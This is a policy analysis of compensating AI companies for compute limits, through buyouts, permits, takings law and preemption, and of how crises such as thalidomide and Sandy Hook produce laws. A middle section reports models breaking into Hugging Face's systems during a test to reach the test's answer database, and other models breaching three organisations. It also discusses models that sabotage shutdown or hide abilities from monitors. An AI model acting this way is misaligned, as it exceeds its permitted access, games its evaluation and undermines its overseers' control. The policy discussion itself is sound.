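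Germany used both auctions and negotiation to close its coal plants. A 2020 law required coal power to end by 2038. Owners of hard coal plants bid the sum they would accept to close, and those who held out risked compulsory closure without payment. In the first auction, according to the federal network regulator, owners agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, or about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the ceiling of €165,000. The government negotiated separately with the main companies that burned lignite, a soft brown coal. It promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, and the companies agreed not to sue.

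Germany promised its coal regions up to €40 billion, about nine times what it promised the lignite companies, and older workers could draw a total of up to €4.8 billion in early-retirement payments. The coal industry was in decline, and its customers could get the same electricity from other sources. An AI company, by contrast, expects to grow quickly, so it would ask for compensation for future profits.

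Substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals mattered most in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited those chemicals. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund for their additional costs that received more than $4 billion in its first three decades. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports an official American estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, with a large net gain even if the country acted alone. Because the expected gain was so large, the government had little need to pay American producers.

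DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them, according to James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). It had also worked on replacements, which it could sell at higher prices once the Montreal Protocol took cheap CFCs off the market. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, depend on better models for most of their business. Their closest equivalent to DuPont's replacements would be a safer way to build equally useful models. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a cap on risk could lead companies to adopt safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. Nobody has such an algorithm ready, though Nvidia might welcome one, since the same work would need ten times as many chips.

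### What full compensation would cost

Suppose a compute rule stranded 20% of one year's AI investment. The four largest hyperscalers planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. Full compensation based on that figure would be $145 billion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. Full compensation would then be $134 billion.

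| Precedent | Payment | How many times larger $145 billion is |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco buyout | $9.6 billion over ten years | 15 |
| Sulphur allowances | $1.3 billion a year in free permits | About 110, for one year |
| German lignite companies | €4.35 billion (about $5 billion) | 29 |
| German coal regions | Up to €40 billion (about $46 billion) | 3 |
| Montreal Protocol fund | More than $4 billion over three decades | About 35 |

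The older sums would be larger in today's money, but not by enough to change the comparison.

If Congress copied the tobacco design and spread the payments over ten years, it would need a levy raising $14.5 billion a year, which is 2.5% of the $580 billion of investment the rule did not affect. The hyperscalers would pay most of the levy and receive most of the money, so as a group they would be compensating themselves.

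The $145 billion also counts money that the companies have not yet spent. If a year's notice let them cancel 60% of the affected projects, $58 billion would be left to compensate. If they could use stranded training chips for inference and keep 70% of their value, the loss without notice would be $43.5 billion. With both notice and reuse, the loss would be about $17 billion, less than twice the tobacco buyout. These percentages are invented, and the 70% figure could easily be too high, because rents would fall if every owner switched to inference at once. If the chips kept only 40% of their value, the loss with notice would be about $35 billion.

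Giving notice also moves losses to other companies. The $87 billion of cancelled projects would include orders placed with Nvidia, its suppliers and construction firms, which would want compensation too. None of these sums covers the value of the models that developers would never build. On the earlier estimate, a training cap could cut Anthropic's value at its offer price by more than $1.1 trillion. No precedent comes close to that amount, so a cash payment might satisfy hardware owners but leave developers as opposed as before.

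### Chips, permits and inference

The government could buy idle chips or lease them. At roughly $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion. Leasing them at $2 an hour would cost $1.75 billion a year, so buying would be cheaper for a halt of two years or more. The government could use a German-style auction to find the owners willing to sell for the least. Chip owners and their lenders would be satisfied, but the developers that rent the chips would get nothing.

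Another problem with a lease is that the owner gets the chips back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of AI pauses between rival countries, finds that growth in computing power during a pause shortens the time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier. Idle chips in a warehouse would add to that danger. The government could instead use the chips it buys. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) considered acquiring AI chips for a public cloud, and such a cloud could give universities a reason to support a buyout.

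Taxpayers may object to any buyout. In *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, already accuses the Trump administration of bailing out AI companies through subsidies and investments. Paying companies for unused chips would be easy to criticise. It would also do badly on a test proposed by Fist and colleagues, that AI policies should have low costs or clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely.

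Exempting existing clusters costs the Treasury nothing and would please their owners. But a cluster the size of Colossus could still finish a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks, so the exemption could defeat the rule. Exemptions also tend to last. The Clean Air Act of 1970 put stricter standards on new power plants than on old ones, and owners responded by keeping old plants running longer. An exemption attached to each chip would expire as the chips wore out, but one attached to a building would let the owner install new chips there indefinitely.

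Tradable permits can compensate companies for a cap without government spending. Suppose cloud companies plan to rent out 100 units of computing at $1 each, and each unit costs them 60 cents, for a profit of $40. A cap cuts the quantity to 80, and the shortage raises the price to $1.20. If the companies get their permits free, their profit rises to $48. If the government auctions the permits and the companies bid their full profit of 60 cents a unit, it collects the $48 and they make nothing. Giving them five-sixths of the permits free would keep their profit at $40. Customers would still get less computing, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips without receiving any permits.

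In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes requiring fewer permits from developers whose models do well in independent safety evaluations. This would reward safety, but it would also give companies a reason to press evaluators for good marks. Christoph warns that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and notes that the European Union issued too many carbon permits at first, which made their price crash. Regulators later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have fallen by about 47%. Issuing too many permits at first might help get a compute cap through a legislature, but the concession is only worth making if someone can tighten the cap afterwards.

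*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines the proposal in the AI Futures Project's Plan A for governments to sell permits for new computing power and robots to the highest bidder and pay the revenue to citizens. An auction that raised $50 billion would give each American about $150. The payments would give voters a visible reason to defend the cap, which a small reduction in risk can't. But the government couldn't also pay that $50 billion to the companies.

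Exempting inference from limits is probably the easiest concession to make. It protects revenue, customers and much of the value of existing chips, and most pacing proposals include it. One exception is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes capping inference but not training in order to make AI more efficient. That would antagonise cloud companies and their customers without restricting the race to train larger models.

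A company that accepts a training cap in return for unrestricted inference could lose that exemption if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments would therefore have to monitor inference as well, down to small clusters. In the extreme case, rivals that did not trust each other's monitoring might insist on switching the chips off.

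### Contracts, permits and payments to people

Government contracts could replace some lost sales, and officials can make the contracts conditional on safety work. But the federal government spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on information technology, while Nvidia's data center business alone had annualized sales of $430 billion in autumn 2026. Officials can also easily withdraw contracts, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

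Faster building permits would be worth more. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes that the government help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, with quick approvals and finance for power plants, if they protect their systems against foreign spies. The deal makes commercial sense for companies, but it would give them more compute, which a compute cap is meant to limit. At Colossus's ratio of chips to power, one such zone would hold more than 3 million H100s.

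Congress has already given away some of this bargaining power. On 1 December 2026 the House voted 249 to 176 to pass the energy bill that the Senate had approved in November, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). The bill speeds up approval of projects on federal land, including data centers, and Trump has signalled that he will sign it. The talks were about energy costs and the environment, and nobody obtained a limit on AI development in return.

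Protection from lawsuits would cost the government little at first, because accident victims would bear the losses. Congress used it to build the nuclear power industry, which already needed federal licences. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million. AI developers might accept licensing more readily with a similar shield, but they would then have less reason to prevent accidents. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill on AI audits, is less generous. PolicyRisk reports that it would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

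Congress could offer builders other work, such as power lines or housing, and compensate host communities for lost tax revenue. So far, most offers to these groups have been meant to win their acceptance of more data centers. In February 2026 the White House was drafting a voluntary agreement with AI companies to limit the effect of data centers on household electricity bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House Eyes Voluntary Agreement with AI Companies on Data Center Costs* (2026). Supporters of a freeze would have to make better offers.

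Workers also have reason to distrust federal promises of help. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports, then let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, drew on that program but ordered only a study of aid for people displaced by AI. It did not cover people who might lose work because of limits on AI.

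### What the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Chip owners may get less from it than they expect, because courts treat seizing property very differently from restricting its use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. It would probably have to pay for chips it seized, too. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers for more urgent jobs, because the government had not taken possession of the mines. An order to stop training resembles the mine closures much more than the raisin program.

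For restrictions on use, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. A training cap that left inference unrestricted would probably not require compensation. A freeze that made a half-built data center worthless would be a harder case, because under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the government must usually compensate the owner when a rule removes all of a piece of land's economic value. In *Lucas*, the Court also said that owners of other kinds of property should be aware that new rules might make it worthless, so chips have weaker protection than land.

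Temporary rules are even less likely to require the government to pay compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around a lake was not automatically a taking. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model for 45 days by provisional order, or for 90 days by a final order that can be renewed. A developer would struggle to win compensation for delays that short. It might have a better claim if officials promised to keep a model's weights secret and then disclosed them, because the Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

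A company that wins a takings case normally gets the market value of what it lost, but not the profits it had hoped to make, and the rule stays in force. The law would therefore require only a small part of the sums discussed above. Congress might still choose to pay more to get a bill passed.

### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

The side payment Washington has discussed most is preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. It costs the Treasury nothing, and companies that operate nationwide want it badly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in 2025 that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If that is right, preemption would be worth far more than a chip buyout. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case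 for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

After the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, the White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework for a single national standard. The industry praised it, while lawmakers in states with AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). By June, Axios reported, the administration was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over a package that would override some state AI laws in exchange for protections for children online and against deepfakes. The override would last three years, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The package would have helped parents and performers but included no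 limit on frontier development.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a different exchange in their June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes a three-year block on state laws that specifically target AI model development. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing center. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the transparency and reporting duties to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so states would have given up their powers largely in exchange for rules that two of them already had.

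In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". The co-chairs of a House Democratic AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers in 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use the freeze in court to strike down state laws. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

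The sponsors narrowed the block on state laws when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan's November proposal would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The industry would then face both federal audits and stricter state laws, and would lose most of what it stood to gain by accepting the audits.

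The July bill would still offer developers one valuable concession if its provision on emergency orders survives. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could require the Secretary to justify the order at a hearing and could also challenge it in court. After what happened to Anthropic's Fable in June, a developer might give up a good deal for those protections.

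Preemption has helped win industry support for strong federal regulation before. In 2016 Congress rewrote the main law on industrial chemicals with support from the chemical industry and many environmentalists, and the House passed the bill 403–12. The law barred companies from selling a new chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed its risks, and it limited what states could do about chemicals the agency had dealt with. Chemical companies accepted something close to licensing partly because states had begun to restrict their products.

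Most state AI laws don't yet give developers that kind of reason. SB 53 places little burden on a large company, so developers would concede little for a promise to override it. If California or New York capped training runs, preemption would become valuable enough for developers to accept a federal licence in exchange. But the administration has worked to keep states from passing such strict laws. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that White House intervention gutted a frontier AI bill in Tennessee, and that Missouri legislators faced the possible loss of $900 million in federal broadband money over an AI liability bill. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, thinks a Senate bill on voluntary AI standards could override state laws by implication. If courts agreed, the industry would get preemption without accepting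 any binding duty.

### Building for the buyout and breaking the deal

Promising compensation for a ban can encourage companies to build more before it takes effect, which raises the eventual bill. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a $10 billion data center. It sees a 30% chance of a ban that would leave the site worth $2 billion, and a 70% chance of no ban, which would leave it worth $13 billion. On average the site is worth $9.7 billion, so the company doesn't build. If the government promises to refund the full cost after a ban, the average rises to $12.1 billion and the company builds. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro found the same effect for land in *The Taking of Land* (1984). Governments might do something similar, and Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban could stockpile chips beforehand.

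The usual remedy is to base payments on a past date. The tobacco law used quotas from two years earlier, and the sulphur program used fuel burned before Congress wrote the rules. A compute law could pay only for chips already installed when its sponsors announced it. The government would need a reliable record of who owned the chips on that date, which is one reason to require owners to register them before anyone mentions a buyout.

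Either side may also break the bargain later. Power companies that had saved sulphur allowances saw the price fall from more than $1,000 a ton in late 2005 to less than $1 in 2012. Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013), blame new regulations and court decisions that made the old allowances almost useless. The holders had no claim to compensation, because the 1990 law stated that an allowance was not a property right. A compute permit with the same clause would be easier to tighten as algorithms improved, but companies would not accept as much regulation in exchange for a permit that could lose its value without compensation.

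Contracts give companies better protection. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress then changed the rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court left the new rules in place but held the government liable for damages for breaking its contracts. An AI company selling its chips would want roughly the same protection.

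Companies could take the money and then lobby to end the limit. Yearly instalments that stopped if Congress repealed the limit would give them a reason not to, at least while the payments were worth more than the right to train a new model. The payments would therefore have to keep pace with what the industry expects to earn from new models, and amounts fixed in 2027 could be much too small by 2030.

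## How a crisis changes what is possible

A serious accident could reduce the compensation needed to pass a compute rule, because companies that the public blames for harm are in a weak position to demand it. It could also persuade politicians who had no interest in any bargain to support the rule. But many disasters lead to no new law, and some lead to a law that has little to do with the disaster.

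### Why shocks sometimes produce laws

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three processes that run mostly independently. Problems come to officials' attention through statistics, complaints and disasters. Specialists develop policies, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes with elections, appointments and the public mood. A major law becomes possible when officials are worried about a problem, someone has a workable proposal and politicians see an advantage in passing it. Kingdon called this moment a policy window. It can close because Congress acts or tries and fails, because key people leave office, or because nobody has a proposal ready.

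*After Disaster* (1997), by Thomas Birkland, compares the political effects of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so an industry has little time to prepare its version of events. Birkland found that the effect depended heavily on who was already organised. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for better preparation, but no comparable group did so with hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 broke a deadlock of about 14 years over spill liability, and Congress passed a law the following year.

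A crisis weakens a bill's opponents mainly by drawing attention to the bill. A committee chairman can quietly shelve an obscure bill, but that is harder when reporters are asking about it every day. The opponents still have their money and votes, and they can wait for the attention to fade. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem usually falls once people see how much money and sacrifice solving it would take, or get bored.

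### Thalidomide, Cuba and Sandy Hook

In early 1962 an American drug company could start selling a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a fixed period. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a bill in April 1961 to tighten the rules and lower prices. In June 1962 other senators removed much of it, with help from President John F. Kennedy's administration.

On 15 July The Washington Post reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA later confirmed 17 cases among American children, some of whose mothers had taken samples that a company gave to doctors for trials. After the story, Kennedy asked for a stronger bill. The Senate passed one 78–0 in August, and he signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story. The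 law required the FDA's explicit approval for drugs and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The requirement to prove that drugs worked had little to do with thalidomide, which did help people sleep, and became law because Kefauver's bill already contained it. His proposals on drug patents, which the industry hated most, were not included in the law.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a slower effect. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a narrower treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The Soviet government rejected it. After the crisis both Kennedy and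 Khrushchev wanted an agreement, and in July 1963 the negotiators settled on much the same text in ten days.

The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty 80–19 in September 1963. Kennedy had won over the military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The Cuban Missile Crisis had made both governments want a deal, but they could agree only on the part that both militaries could accept and check.

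On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Barack Obama asked Congress to ban assault weapons and to require background checks on more gun sales. About nine in ten Americans supported the background checks, but four months later the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The weapons ban got 40. New York's legislature, by contrast, passed a strict gun law within five weeks of the shooting.

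The country had an assault weapons ban from 1994 to 2004, so a lack of preparation doesn't explain the federal failure on gun control. Gun owners were an organised bloc in many states, and they would remember the vote long after other people had stopped thinking about it. Drug companies had money but no comparable mass following, and the 1962 law let them keep selling most of their products. AI developers resemble the drug companies more closely, though investors and building unions would side with them. However, the president wanted the new law or treaty in all three cases, so none of them shows how a shock would work under a president who opposed it.

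### The breach and the bills that followed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking skills. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. The models combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment with others at Hugging Face to reach a database that held solutions to the test. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) had taken part in the attack. There were no known physical injuries.

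| Date in 2026 | Response | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
| September | Senate inquiry into OpenAI; California study of safety rules | No new duties for developers |
| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not enacted; expires in January |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary |
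| 4 October | Federal "Super Intelligence Force" | Working with companies on the accord |

The Kill Switch Act was a direct response to the breach, although Nairametrics reports that its sponsor, Congressman Ted Lieu, also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its abilities from monitors or obtained its own weights without permission. It could also intervene if a model's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of economic damage.

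The department could order a company to limit access to a model, disable one ability, give the model less computing power or shut it down, but the order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry out the order, and inspectors could check the result. These orders are the only part of the bill that would affect compute. Each would apply to one model after one incident, and the company could still use the same chips for something else.

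The FRONTIER Act is a better example of Kingdon's theory, because its sponsors had most of a proposal ready when the breach drew attention to such ideas. The act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the sponsors had released on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days before that draft, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026).

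The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, Broadband Breakfast reports. Its duties increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, explains that the government would license competing audit organisations and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Developers would still not need a licence to train a model. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

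Neither bill moved quickly. The House Science Committee approved 11 other bills from the June package over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December, Trahan was adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

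Other events kept the subject in the news. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin thinks Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Also in September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. Axios also reports that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers began before OpenAI's disclosure. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to study new safety rules, including a mandatory kill switch, according to Scripps News.

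### The White House accord

The Trump administration responded by asking companies to regulate themselves. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how Washington would treat frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

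Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they enter computer systems they weren't meant to. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. These layers would address the kind of failure that happened in July, but they wouldn't limit how large a model a company trains or how many chips it uses.

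The pact's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies over foreign investment points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord could still have legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns that regulators might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and that a listed company could face a securities case if its statements about the accord misled investors. Companies might also write the controls into their contracts with suppliers. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US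 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet those dates, a later Congress could make the existing audits compulsory rather than design new ones.

### What was binding by December

By 4 December 2026, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had enacted none of the three bills, and no new federal rule limited the compute an American company could use to train a model. Keith reports that speakers at a Washington conference that week were still arguing about what the states should do without a comprehensive federal law. More time had already passed than between the thalidomide story and the new drug law, and slightly more than between Sandy Hook and the Senate's vote.

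One binding federal rule from these months did concern access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centers outside China. Lau and colleagues link the pressure over chip exports to a different shock, which began on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that American officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, a Chinese intelligence asset. The department may have been working on the rule already. The rule needed no vote in Congress, and it targeted China.

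After the July shock, the problem was clear and proposals existed, but Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed binding rules. The bills' slow progress therefore doesn't prove that the shock failed. November's election changed control of Congress from January 2027, so support for milder bills could survive until a more favourable Congress meets, which did not happen after Sandy Hook.

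### How a crisis could misfire

People may conclude that one company set up one test badly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system had done what someone directed it to do, and had found security flaws on the way. On that view, OpenAI needed a better sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test models, and Congress had no reason to hurry. In July, a columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that most people were treating the breach as a mistake to learn from, with no need for new laws. This explanation became less convincing at the end of July, when Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that had also been set up wrongly.

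A shock can also make a government speed up the development of a technology. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Congress created NASA and put more money into science education within a year. If Americans blamed a Chinese model for an attack, many politicians would call for a stronger American one. A government could also decide that private companies were too careless and take over their largest clusters, which would not necessarily reduce training. Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its work as reaching out to consumers, religious groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies. That work is much more limited than a takeover, but the force would be an obvious body to give new powers to after a disaster.

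A rushed law can miss the problem it was meant to address, as the Kill Switch Act may do by exempting structured tests. Thierer also warns that companies might do only the minimum such a law required and stop competing on safety. A cap on training compute adopted the day after the Hugging Face attack would have limited future models but not the ones that carried it out, which had already learned to hack. Supporters of a cap would have to explain this to voters who wanted protection from the models they had just read about.

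Smaller scandals have tended to produce narrow rules. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives examples from an earlier period of AI policy, including an act on AI in job interviews and a California law that requires automated accounts to disclose that they are automated. Each rule closely matched the complaint behind it, which probably helped it pass. To support a compute rule, legislators would have to extrapolate from an accident they have seen to the risk of a larger one.

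### Writing the law before the disaster

Wiblin wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think carefully, because willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than it is today. Drafting early matters because that willingness may fade. If a shock multiplies willingness by *k* and it then halves every *h* weeks, it stays high enough to pass a strong law that needs *R* times today's level for *h* × log₂(*k*/*R*) weeks.

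In an example with invented numbers, a law needs five times today's political willingness to pass, and willingness halves every six weeks after a crisis. A crisis that raises willingness tenfold leaves six weeks to pass the law, and one that raises it a hundredfold leaves 26. Eight weeks of drafting would use up the first window and leave 18 weeks of the second, about as long as the Senate took to vote after Sandy Hook. Under these assumptions, a shock ten times as strong gives legislators about 20 more weeks, not ten times as long. Willingness rarely falls so smoothly in practice, since new revelations or an election can revive it.

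Wiblin expects a severe shock to change the debate itself. Today's proposals try to interfere with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference. Many of the legislators involved would know little about AI and would need a message they could explain. He guesses it would be "ban superintelligence". That slogan is now more awkward because an order Trump signed on the day of the accord tells federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so opponents could say that supporters of a ban wanted to abolish chatbots.

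People who draft policies to pass after a disaster can look as if they are hoping for one. Naomi Klein argued in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) that governments and companies have used crises to impose policies that voters would otherwise have rejected. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act included surveillance powers that officials had sought before the attacks, and many members had no time to read it. A compute law that appeared fully written the morning after an accident would arouse similar suspicion, particularly among people who already believe AI warnings are a hoax or a commercial tactic.

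Secrecy causes much of this distrust, and drafters can avoid it by publishing early. Kefauver held public hearings on the drug industry for more than a year before he introduced his bill. Fathom credits Obernolte and Trahan with improving the FRONTIER Act by releasing a draft and inviting criticism. Drafters of a compute cap could do the same and add an expiry date, so that Congress would have to reconsider the law once people had calmed down. Publishing early would give opponents more time to attack the text, but supporters could truthfully say they had proposed it before anyone was hurt.

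Congress also needs someone who can quickly establish what happened. Lau and colleagues report that the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which members of both parties launched in the House in November, plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI incidents. That could help keep Congress from basing a law on the first explanation that someone offers with confidence.

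### Which shocks could overcome a veto

Shocks differ in how many people notice them, how clearly investigators can trace them to an AI model, and how many people they harm.

| Shock | Visibility | Attribution | People harmed | Likely effect in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation or alarming test result | Low outside the field | Clear | None | Hearings |
| Another breach of a company's systems | A few days of news | Clear if the developer has logs | Few or none | More support for reporting and kill switches |
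| Banks or hospitals stop working | Millions notice at once | Possibly unclear for weeks | Some deaths | Perhaps two-thirds for emergency powers |
| A model nobody can fully shut down | High and continuing | Clear | Uncertain | Best chance of a pause |
| Pandemic from an AI-designed germ | Extreme | Probably disputed for years | Thousands or more | Very strong laws, perhaps aimed at laboratories or a foreign country |

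The number of deaths in a crisis is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether a law will pass. Thalidomide affected few American children but led to stricter drug laws. Photographs from Europe showed what could have happened in the United States, and it was clear which drug was responsible. After 26 people were killed at Sandy Hook, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers failed to get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. In 2022, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a much narrower gun law in about a month. The votes were 65–33 in the Senate and 234–193 in the House, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

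A pandemic could do more harm than anything else in the table and still lead to no compute rule. American intelligence agencies disagreed for years about where Covid-19 came from, and investigators might find it just as hard to prove that a model had helped design a germ. A model that kept running after its developer tried to switch it off would be a much simpler case, even if it had hurt nobody yet. It would also focus attention directly on chips, because governments would want to know where such a model could run.

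Strict regulation may be more likely to pass after two shocks than after one. After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, the House passed a mild accounting bill that suited President George W. Bush. A Senate committee approved a stricter one in June 2002, a week before the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an even larger fraud. The Senate then passed the strict bill 97–0, and Bush signed the final law on 30 July. The second scandal made it hard to blame one bad company, and the strict bill was already written. However, Bush was only reluctant to regulate and, unlike Trump, had not made opposition to regulation a personal cause.

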